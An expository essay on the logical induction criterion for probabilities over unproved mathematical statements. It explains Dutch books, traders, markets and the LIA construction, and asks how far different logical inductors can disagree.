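# The logical induction criterion: a standard of rational belief that can be met in many ways

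## Uncertainty about mathematics and what a standard of belief can settle

The logical induction criterion tests the probabilities that a reasoner, human or machine, with limited computing power assigns to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Roughly, a reasoner passes if no betting strategy that runs fast enough can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. The paper also gives an algorithm that passes. Infinitely many others pass too, and some of them disagree forever about some statements. Judging whether that is a defect requires understanding what uncertainty about mathematics is and why ordinary probability theory does not allow for it.

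### Not knowing a digit of pi

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure what it will output, and Garrabrant and colleagues separate two reasons for this. The output may depend on an input set by a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and the observer can resolve it only by looking, because thinking can't reveal how the coin fell. Alternatively, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. The observer knows the definition of pi, which settles the digit, but hasn't done the calculation, which a laptop can finish in under a second. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and more thinking could remove it.

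Most real ignorance is partly empirical and partly logical. An engineer who doubts that a bridge will hold may lack a measurement of the steel and may also not have finished the calculation. Purely logical uncertainty is also common. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) described how people doing numerical work take the latest term of a convergent sequence for its limit merely because the last three terms lie close together. They have proved nothing, but they think it very likely, and they save time. Mathematicians do something similar with conjectures. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs lie just 2 apart) began to look more likely, though nobody could say how much more. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) considers a recent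 example from game theory, in which programs read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that has not yet found a proof of what its opponent will do may need some degree of confidence about it in the meantime.

### Bets that lose either way

The standard laws of probability limit which numbers a person may assign to statements. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and a statement that is certainly true gets 1. When two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Beliefs that obey these laws are called coherent. Between the world wars, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws with an argument about bets, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains in detail. In this argument, someone who gives a statement probability *q* should regard *q* dollars as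 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Now suppose a person gives probability 1/3 to heads on the next toss and also 1/3 to not heads. The person's fair price is then $1 for a ticket that pays $3 on heads, and $1 for a ticket that pays $3 on not heads. A bookmaker buys one of each from the person, for $2 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the person owes $3 whatever happens and loses $1. Yet each sale looks fair to the person when considered alone, because the expected payout is 1/3 of $3, or $1, which equals the price.

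This set of bets is a Dutch book, meaning that each bet is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together they lose the reasoner money whatever happens. If the person's two probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.6, the bookmaker would have sold the tickets instead of buying them. The person would have paid $1.80 for each ticket, or $3.60 for a pair that returns exactly $3. Anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability is open to some Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that anyone whose probabilities obey those laws is safe from Dutch books, at least for finite sets of bets.

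The argument holds even if the person never loses money, whether because they refuse to bet or because the bookmaker takes the wrong side of the bets. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and the example supports this view fairly well, because the two tickets together are certain to pay $3 and the person prices them at $2.

### Certainty about every theorem

This is hard to fault for coins, but it causes trouble in mathematics, where "certainly true" covers a great deal. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms from which one proves theorems. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers. A sentence is decidable if the theory proves it or refutes it (proves its negation), and independent if the theory does neither. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic has independent sentences, including the one that expresses the consistency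 of Peano arithmetic. Every claim about a particular digit of pi is decidable, because a long enough calculation settles it and one can write out that calculation as a proof.

A coherent reasoner must give every theorem probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a digit of pi. Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that S is true. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if 1+1=2, then S" is also true, and it is provable. Coherence requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose a reasoner instead prices a $1 ticket on A at 90 cents and one on B at 50 cents. A bookmaker can sell the reasoner the ticket on A, buy the ticket on B, and keep the 40-cent difference. If A is true, B is too, and the two payouts cancel. If A is false, the bookmaker owes nothing and may still collect on B.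 The reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of S as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of S, so S must have probability 0.

Only probabilities of 0 and 1 are coherent here, which rules out 1/10, the number almost anyone would give before doing the calculation. Good gave the same example in 1950, using the millionth digit. He found 1/10 the natural figure for betting purposes but admitted that his own theory, like most others, forced him to reject it. A coherent reasoner must already know every logical consequence of what it knows, a demand philosophers call logical omniscience. If the twin prime conjecture follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, then a coherent reasoner who accepts those axioms is already certain of it, however long mathematicians take to find a proof.

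Applied to mathematics, the classical Dutch book penalises ignorance as well as inconsistency. Someone who gives S a probability of 1/10 faces a sure loss. If S is true, a bookmaker can buy the $1 ticket for 10 cents and collect the dollar; if S is false, the bookmaker can sell the ticket for 10 cents and pay nothing. But the bookmaker has to know which way to bet, so somebody must first work out the digit. In the coin example, the bookmaker needed to know only the two prices. Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adopts it, noting that a reasoner who lacks a single logical fact is open to a Dutch book of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, plausibly, that a person who has no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable with a confidence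 of 0.5 than with full confidence, even if the sentence happens to be a logical truth and only the 0.5 exposes her to a loss.

Good's remedy was to restrict his axiom that equivalent statements have equal probability to cases where "you have seen that E and F are equivalent". A set of beliefs then becomes unreasonable only when someone finds the contradiction in it. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking likewise proposed weaker versions of coherence and of the Dutch book test, for people who have not yet drawn all the consequences of their beliefs.

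Changes of this sort again allow a probability of 1/10, but they also allow 9/10. A person who has seen no calculation of the millionth digit could give 9/10 to its being a 7, spread the remaining tenth over the other nine digits, and break none of Good's rules. Garrabrant and colleagues object to all such proposals because they require coherence only once a proof is found and leave open what the probabilities should be until then. Good wrote of his theory in general that "it leaves a little freedom of choice to the individual", and he contrasted it with Harold Jeffreys's view that a given body of evidence fixes a single reasonable degree of belief.

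### What one can ask of a standard

Good and Jeffreys disagreed about how many answers a standard of belief should allow. Whether anyone can meet the standard and whether meeting it benefits the reasoner are separate questions.

In school algebra, an equation can have a solution without having only one. Among ordinary numbers, x = x + 1 has no solution, x + 1 = 3 has one, x² = 9 has two, and x + y = 1 has infinitely many. The equation x² = 9 isn't defective because both 3 and −3 solve it. But to find the side of a square room with an area of nine square metres, a person also needs to know that lengths are positive.

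A standard of belief is satisfiable if at least one reasoner can meet it, and it has uniqueness if exactly one set of beliefs, or one method, meets it. Coherence fixes a single probability for some statements but not for others. For a coin toss, it requires only that the probabilities of heads and tails sum to 1, so one half each is allowed, and so are 0.9 and 0.1. For the decidable sentences of Peano arithmetic, it requires probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes. For the independent sentences, it again allows more than one probability.

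Coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic exist, but no computer program can compute them. A program that computed them to within a tenth would separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences, and logicians have long known that no program can do that. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how the difficulty depends on what is required of the probabilities. In a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, every *truth* of arithmetic gets probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does. If only the theorems have to get probability 1, some formulas do define suitable probabilities, but no program can compute them.

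Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the obstacle by not requiring a single finished set of probabilities. Their reasoner publishes a new list of probabilities each day and may keep revising it forever. A program can generate a sequence of lists that meets their criterion. These lists approach coherent probabilities, though no program computes the limit.

A standard of belief can be satisfiable and still be too weak to be useful. Suppose the only requirement were that the probability of each theorem eventually reach 1. A program could meet it by giving every sentence probability 0, listing proofs one after another, and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. We could learn nothing from it that was not already in the list of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this program to explain why they also want good probabilities well before the proofs arrive. Requiring coherence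 in the limit would not be enough either. A reasoner might be certain that some slow computation will output 0, and equally certain that it will output 1, until the computation finishes. If it corrected itself every time, its limiting beliefs could still be perfectly coherent, even though its beliefs on every question were useless until the answer was known.

### Three ways to agree

Uniqueness can mean several things, because two reasoners who revise their probabilities every day can agree in more than one sense. Suppose Anna and Boris both work with Peano arithmetic. They disagree on day 100 if Anna gives probability 0.1 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and Boris gives it 0.25. Later someone calculates the digit, and both move towards 0 or both towards 1. If the same happens with every sentence that the theory proves or refutes, they agree in the limit on decidable sentences.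 An independent sentence has no proof or refutation in the theory, so Anna's probability may settle at 0.3 and Boris's at 0.8, and nothing the theory proves will show either of them wrong. They agree in the limit on everything only if they also settle on the same probabilities for independent sentences.

Two reasoners who agree in the limit on every sentence can still disagree every day, as long as they keep disagreeing about new sentences. Agreement in the limit on decidable sentences is easy to achieve. The program that waits for proofs agrees in this way with any reasoner that eventually believes the theorems and disbelieves what the theory refutes.

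Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities of any reasoner meeting the logical induction criterion for a theory converge to 1 on theorems and to 0 on refutable sentences, so all such reasoners agree in the limit on at least these sentences. For an independent sentence, Garrabrant and colleagues state only that the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the limits together obey the laws of probability. These laws prevent an independent sentence from having a lower limiting probability than another that provably implies it, but they do not determine its exact value.

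Many programs can meet the logical induction criterion while disagreeing with one another from day to day, and on independent sentences they can disagree forever. Does this count against the criterion as a standard of rational belief, or is it enough that reasoners can meet it and are better for doing so? The answer depends largely on whether anyone can narrow the set of solutions, and on whether a standard with many solutions can guide the design of AI systems.

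## What the logical induction criterion says and how an algorithm meets it

Like the Dutch book argument, the logical induction criterion is about bets, but it applies to a whole history of prices instead of a single set. To state it exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues need a growing list of theorems, a sequence of daily price lists, a definition of a betting strategy and a way to value bets on questions that are still open.

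### Theorems, prices and trades

The theorems come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that each day publishes a growing but finite list of established sentences and never removes one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Every theorem eventually appears, though some appear extremely late.

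A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, which is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. The reasoner must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares in the sentence at that price. A share is a $1 ticket like those in the Dutch book argument.

A trader is a betting strategy against this market. For each day it supplies a formula that uses the prices up to and including that day's to calculate how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. The formula may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by any quantity that cannot fall below 1. For example, a formula might compare the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", which is true in exactly the same cases. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45, the formula buys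 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A", which makes a small profit whether or not A is true. The trader is efficiently computable if some program can write down the formula for day *n* in time at most polynomial in *n*.

### What a trader is worth before the answers are in

Shares in an unproved sentence have no settled value, so the criterion takes into account every way of valuing them that the evidence still allows. Garrabrant and colleagues call any assignment of true or false to all sentences a "world". A world is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence published so far true and follows the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, it must make "A or B" true exactly when it makes at least one of A and B true.

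A plausible world doesn't have to respect anything else. A sentence that begins with "there is a number such that" is treated as a single unit, with no internal structure. So until the deductive process publishes the connection, a plausible world may make "7 has this property" true and "there is a number with this property" false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm receives only items like "#92305 or #19666 is true" from the deductive process. The requirements are this weak because a program can check in finite time whether the truth values a world assigns to finitely many sentences fit the published list, but no program can decide in general whether those values contradict the axioms.

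One of the paper's examples shows how the valuation works. A trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and takes in $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. Before the deductive process publishes "1+1=2", the worst plausible world is one where 1+1 is not 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true. There, the four shares the trader bought are worthless, it owes $4 on the shares it sold, and its net worth is −$6.47. In the best plausible world, its net worth is $1.53. Once the process publishes "1+1=2", the trader's net worth is $1.53 in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents in those where it is true. The trader is then ahead in every plausible world, although the conjecture is still open.

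*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid $1 only when a proof appeared, the market would be betting on whether sentences are provable, not on whether they are true. An independent sentence and its negation would both be worth nothing, because neither ever gets a proof. When shares are valued in plausible worlds instead, one share of each is worth $1 in total, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every such world.

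### When a trader exploits a market

T₁ + … + Tₙ stands for everything the trader holds after day *n*, including cash and debts, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value of those holdings in world W. The trader's plausible net worth is the collection of these values for every day *n* and every world W plausible on day *n*. The trader exploits the market if this collection has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that its possible losses are limited while its possible gains grow without limit.

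Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the theorem appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader holds nine shares, which are worthless in the worst plausible world, so it is down $4.50 there. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, and by day 1,000 it is ahead by $500. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

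The same strategy would fail if the sentence were independent and its price stayed at 50 cents. There would always be a plausible world in which the strategy gained 50 cents a day, but there would also be one in which it lost 50 cents a day, and its total loss there would grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a trader can profit from the prices of independent sentences. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, every plausible world makes at least one of the two true. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, or $15 ahead in worlds where both are true. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can keep buying and its net worth will rise without limit, even though no proof of A or of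 B will ever appear. If B is the negation of A, the trader needn't wait for any theorem, because no plausible world makes both false.

A market meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor over that process.

The criterion allows much that the classical Dutch book argument forbids. A logical inductor may post incoherent prices on any day, and a trader may profit from them, as long as the trader's winnings do not grow without limit while its risk stays limited. The criterion also addresses Eells's objection that a bookmaker could beat any reasoner by knowing one more logical fact. The bookmaker must find its bets in limited computing time, and it can win only a limited amount from one extra fact if the reasoner eventually corrects the price.

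Garrabrant and colleagues' central theorem is that, for every deductive process, some computable market meets the logical induction criterion. Such a market therefore exists for every theory whose axioms a program can list, including Peano arithmetic and set theory with its usual axioms. They prove the theorem by constructing the market, and the construction works only because of a restriction on traders.

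### A sentence about its own price

A trader's order must vary continuously with the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the number of shares. The formulas described above all have this property, since none of the permitted operations can produce a jump. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the need for this restriction with a sentence that means, in effect, "my price is below 50 cents". Because a computer program generates the market's prices, a sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own price on a particular day.

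No price for this sentence is accurate. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and each share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and each share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price would gain at least 50 cents either way. By moving on to a new sentence of the same kind whenever the deductive process settled the last one, it could repeat this forever without ever risking more than a dollar. It would exploit every market, so no reasoner could meet the criterion.

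A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. It then neither buys nor sells at 50 cents. At that price the sentence is false, so 50 cents is far too much to pay for it, but this trader doesn't profit from the mistake. A trader that switches more steeply, between 49.9 and 50.1 cents, still has a price at which it doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on precision, since the trader sees the prices but cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in them.

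Forecasting theorists already knew of this difficulty. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer discuss a sequence of events, devised by the statistician Dawid, in which each event happens if and only if the forecaster has given it a probability below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. If only continuous betting strategies test the forecasts, a forecaster can respond with probabilities that approach 0.5, and anyone who reads those probabilities with finite precision cannot detect the error.

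*Market Logic I*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relaxes strict continuity by using rules that may permit a whole range of orders at a single price. A trader may then buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price above it, as long as its rule permits every order between that purchase and that sale at exactly 50 cents. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees a workable price for such rules. The essential requirement is that no trader can switch from buying to selling without some price at which it is allowed to trade nothing.

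### Setting prices against a single trader

Garrabrant and colleagues call their market LIA, for logical induction algorithm, and build it from three subroutines. MarketMaker sets prices against one trader, Budgeter limits a trader's losses, and TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one.

Each day, MarketMaker receives the trader's formula before it posts prices, so it can work out what the trader would order at any prices it might choose. It must find prices for day *n* at which the trader's order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

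Vovk and colleagues had already shown that, with only one sentence for sale, the forecaster can post a price at which the trader cannot gain, whether the sentence is true or false. If the trader's formula gives an order of zero at some price, the forecaster posts that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the forecaster posts $1, and the trader pays $1 for something worth at most $1. If the trader would sell at every price, the forecaster posts $0, and the trader receives nothing for a promise that may cost it money. There are no other cases, because the formula is continuous, so a trader who would buy at some prices and sell at others must order zero at some price in between.

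Several sentences are harder to price than one, because the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. A list of prices for two sentences is a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, a list for three is a point in a cube, and so on. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from such a shape to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the function leaves unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues apply his theorem to a function that adjusts prices. The function adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices (a negative number if the trader would sell), then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. They admit that adding quantities of shares to prices is odd, but it works. At a fixed point the adjustment changes no price, so for each sentence the trader either makes no trade, buys at $1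 or sells at $0, and none of these can gain money in any world.

Brouwer's theorem shows that such prices exist but not how to find them, and they may not be fractions that a program can write down. MarketMaker therefore searches for approximate prices. It goes through all finite lists of fractional prices in some order, tests each, and stops at the first that keeps the trader's gain to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Each test takes finite time because *m* sentences allow at most 2ᵐ combinations of true and false. The search is certain to end because the trader's possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so all price lists close enough to the fixed point pass the test, and some of these consist entirely of fractions.

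The trader's total gain is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which stays below $1 however long it trades. Its net worth has an upper bound, so it doesn't exploit the market. MarketMaker achieves this without using any theorems, since its prices limit the trader's gains in every world, plausible or not.

### Three prices for one sentence

MarketMaker's search can have more than one correct answer. Consider a trader that deals in a single sentence and, at price *p*, buys

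−(*p* − 0.2)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.8)

shares of it. At a price of 0 this comes to 0.08 shares, so the trader buys. At 0.3 it comes to −0.01, so the trader sells one hundredth of a share. At 0.6 it buys 0.008 shares, and at a price of 1 it sells 0.08. It orders nothing at 0.2, at 0.5 and at 0.8. All three prices are fixed points of the price adjustment, and there are no others.

| Price | What the trader does |
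|---|---|
| below 0.2 | buys |
| 0.2 | nothing |
| between 0.2 and 0.5 | sells |
| 0.5 | nothing |
| between 0.5 and 0.8 | buys |
| 0.8 | nothing |
| above 0.8 | sells |

On day 10 MarketMaker must keep the trader's gain to at most 1/1,024 of a dollar. Only prices in three narrow bands meet this limit: about 19.4 to 22.7 cents, 47.7 to 52.3 cents, and 77.3 to 80.6 cents. The posted price's band depends only on the order of the search. A program that tries fractions with small denominators first will test 0, 1 and then 1/2, where it stops. One that counts upwards in tenths will stop at 0.2, and one that counts downwards in tenths will stop at 0.8. On the first three days the limit is 12.5 cents or more, which every price meets, so the program posts the first price it tries.

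MarketMaker can choose 0.5 because it checks only how much the trader could gain, and at 0.5 the trader gains nothing. In an ordinary market, supply and demand might favour 0.2 or 0.8 instead. This trader buys just above 0.5 and sells just below it, so a price that moved in response to orders would drift away from 0.5 to one of those two prices.

If the sentence is independent, no theorem will show that one of the three prices was the right one. In LIA, many other traders would also trade the sentence, and their orders could remove some of these prices or create new ones. But Brouwer's theorem allows several fixed points, and the combined orders of many traders can produce several, just as a single trader's can.

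### Limiting losses

MarketMaker can set prices that keep any one trader from exploiting the market, but applying it to the simple sum of all traders would not stop each of them from doing so. If one trader gains $1 every day and another loses $1 every day, their sum gains nothing, so MarketMaker would allow prices at which the first trader exploits the market.

Budgeter keeps one trader's losses from offsetting another's gains. It takes a trader and a whole-number budget of *b* dollars, and returns a version of the trader that can never be down by more than *b* in any plausible world. Each day it computes, for every plausible world, how much of the budget is left and how much the new order could lose. If the order could lose more than is left in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales the whole order down. For example, if a trader with a $5 budget is down $3 in some plausible world and its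 next order could lose $4 there, Budgeter halves the order because only $2 is left. If the original trader's net worth has already fallen to −*b* or lower in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. The scaling varies continuously with the day's prices, so the result is still a legitimate trader.

A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, a limit on its losses, so a budget larger than that limit never restricts it. In the example of "1+1=2" at 50 cents, the trader was down $4.50 on the day before the theorem appeared. A $4 budget would have forced it to stop by then, but with a $5 budget it trades exactly as before and goes on making money.

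Budgeter is also the only subroutine through which theorems affect LIA's prices. Before "1+1=2" appears on the list, buyers and sellers of that sentence both risk part of their budgets. Afterwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so anyone who sells it for less than $1 loses money in all of them and eventually runs out, while buyers at those prices risk nothing and grow richer. Selling can't offset the growing demand below $1, so the prices MarketMaker can accept move closer and closer to $1.

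### Combining every trader

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard workaround, which is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day *n* they run each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if it hasn't produced a valid trading formula by then, they count its order as zero. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader at least once and nothing else.

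Trader number *k* joins on day *k*, so TradingFirm has only finitely many traders at any time. It runs each trader with every budget of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, because nobody can know in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. It multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds up the results. The program can compute this sum even though there are infinitely many budgets, because on any given day a trader's orders so far have a computable maximum size. Budgets above that size have no effect, so the program can combine all of those versions into a single term.

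Because of the weights, the firm can never be down by more than $2. A version of a trader with budget *b* can lose at most *b* dollars and has a weight of 1/2ᵇ, so the weighted losses of one trader's versions add up to at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2 dollars. The *k*th trader's total is then multiplied by its own weight of 1/2ᵏ, and these weights sum to 1.

Many of the firm's traders do not estimate whether any sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences from older methods that combine the predictions of many experts. For example, a trader can detect that a sentence and its negation together cost much less than $1, then buy both and profit, without using any information about what the sentence means. Each such trader corrects one kind of error in the prices, and other traders correct the rest.

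### Why nobody can exploit the prices

On each day n, LIA runs TradingFirm and then MarketMaker. TradingFirm builds one combined formula from the past prices, and MarketMaker finds new prices at which that formula gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. These prices become the day's list, and TradingFirm uses them when it builds the next day's formula.

The proof that LIA meets the criterion is by contradiction. Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. It is number *k* on the list, and missing the days before it joined changes its net worth by only a limited amount. For some budget *b*, its budgeted version also exploits the prices, and TradingFirm contains that version with weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Because this weight is fixed, the version's weighted gain is still unlimited, while all the other members together can lose at most $2. TradingFirm would then exploit the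 prices too. But MarketMaker always keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no such trader exists.

Suppose, for instance, LIA priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and the trader who buys one share a day is number 1 on the list. The version of this trader with a $5 budget has weight 1/64. By day 400 it would be $200 ahead, which adds $3.125 to the firm's net worth. Even if every other member had lost all it could, the firm would be more than $1 ahead, which MarketMaker's prices make impossible. LIA must therefore raise the price at some point. By the same argument, no trader can win more than a fixed limit, which depends on its place on the list.

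The traders lose this contest partly because LIA is much slower than they are. Each day it simulates a growing number of traders, values their orders in every world it is considering, and searches through price lists by brute force. The number of worlds can double with every additional sentence. The criterion allows this because it limits the traders' running time but not the market's, which only has to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "abysmal" and offer the algorithm as a proof that the criterion can be met, not as a practical tool.

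### What the construction leaves open

The criterion itself involves arbitrary choices because it is always relative to a deductive process. Someone has to choose a theory and a schedule for publishing its theorems. One process might list them by length of proof, and another might prioritize theorems about prime numbers. The published sentences don't have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could report the pixels of a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict the camera's pictures.

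The meaning of "efficient" is another choice. Polynomial time is mathematically convenient. For example, a program that runs two polynomial-time programs in sequence also takes polynomial time. But Garrabrant and colleagues write in their shorter 2017 paper that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition". If only traders that run in quadratic time counted, every market that passes the present test would still pass, and others might too, including some that take less time to compute but miss more patterns. The language for trading formulas can also be changed. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own version somewhat arbitrary and mention simpler formulas, built from straight-line segments, as one alternative.

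The criterion also assumes classical logic, because it requires plausible worlds to respect "and", "or" and "not". *Market Logic I* argues that the framework gives no independent support to classical logic or classical probability, because it assumes both from the start. The essay reports that Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not sum to $1 unless one assumes that the sentence or its negation holds.

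A programmer who wants to run LIA still has to make several choices. The order of the traders matters because a trader in tenth place has only 1/512 of the weight it would have in first place, and that order depends on such things as the programming language and the numbering of programs. The weights could use powers of 3 instead of powers of 2, since the proof requires only that every weight is positive, that the firm's possible losses have a finite total, and that a program can compute the sum. MarketMaker's tolerance could shrink at another rate, as long as the tolerances for all days add up to a finite amount. When several prices pass MarketMaker's test, the search order determines which one it posts.

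The proof holds for every combination of these decisions. Two programmers who agree on the theory, the publishing schedule and the meaning of "efficient" can therefore write versions of LIA that both meet the criterion but give different prices, in some cases forever.

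## How much two reasoners that meet the criterion can differ

Suppose Anna and Boris each run a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and their programs post different prices. Some of these differences can last forever, but others have to disappear, because a market that kept them would lose unlimited money to some trader.

### Prices that settle

Neither market can go on changing its price for a sentence by large amounts forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price in a logical inductor converges, using a trader that buys low and sells high. If Anna's price for some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, the trader would buy one share whenever the price fell below 45 cents and sell it when the price rose above 55. Each round earns at least 10 cents and leaves the trader holding nothing, so it keeps the profit whether the sentence is true or false. It never risks more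 than the price of one share. After 1,000 rounds it is at least $100 ahead in every world, and the rounds never stop, so it exploits the market. (Traders must respond continuously to prices, so the full proof uses orders that grow gradually as the price moves through a narrow band.)

This trader's strategy does not depend on what the sentence says or whether the theory decides it, so the theorem also covers independent sentences. Anna's price and Boris's price will each converge, but the argument does not show how close their limits are.

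Each reasoner's limiting beliefs must also obey the rules of probability. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that A and B cannot both be true, while Anna's prices settle near 20 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Once the deductive process has published the proof's conclusion, a trader can sell a share of "A or B" for 60 cents and buy one share each of A and B for 50 cents in total. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader makes 10 cents a day for as long as the prices stay there. Similar traders force the price of every theorem towards $1 and the price of every refutable sentence towards $0. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the limits form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of answering every question the theory leaves open. Boris's limits also form such a distribution, but possibly a different one.

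### Theorems ahead of their proofs

Logical inductors have to do better than a program that waits for proofs, which also gets every theorem right in the end. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows enormously with its input and no single proof covers all inputs. Each input *n* has its own proof, which consists of running the program and recording the result. Let the *n*th sentence be "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". That sentence is quick to write down, even if its proof would take centuries.

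Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches $1. The same holds for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems. If Anna's price for the *n*th sentence were below 90 cents on day *n* for infinitely many *n*, a trader could buy one share on such a day and hold it until the deductive process had settled the sentence before buying another. It would have at most one share at stake and would earn at least 10 cents each time. The trader would exploit Anna even if the wait were a day for the first share and a million years for the tenth, because the definition of exploitation includes no interest rate and no deadline.

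A logical inductor can come to believe theorems before its deductive process proves them, and by an ever-growing margin. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the later ones, even those he was far from being able to prove.

For each tolerance, the theorem guarantees a day after which the prices stay within it, but that day can be arbitrarily late. Anna's prices might reflect the pattern by day 1,000 and Boris's only by day 10¹⁰⁰. These guarantees are pointwise, meaning that each trader's opportunity eventually disappears, but nobody knows in advance when.

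Another of the paper's theorems relates each market's current prices to its future ones. Suppose Anna's limiting prices for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences follow a pattern that a program can compute quickly. Then, for large enough *n*, her market prices the *n*th sentence close to its limiting price from day *n* onward. The same holds for Boris's market and his limits, so if the two sets of limits differ, the disagreement will show up early in their prices.

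### Digits that look random

Now suppose the *n*th sentence states that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that no real computer could reach the digit even for *n* = 4. Ten cents seems the right price if the market has no way to predict such digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns this price if the sequence looks random to that particular market.

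They define "looks random" with weightings. A weighting gives each day a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. An efficient program has to supply the formula for each weight, and the formula may refer continuously to the market's own prices up to that day, just as a trader's may. Write *t* = 1 if the sentence for a given day is a theorem and *t* = 0 if the theory refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* for the market if, for every such weighting,

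(*w*₁*t*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

converges to *p*. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* then converges to *p* as well.

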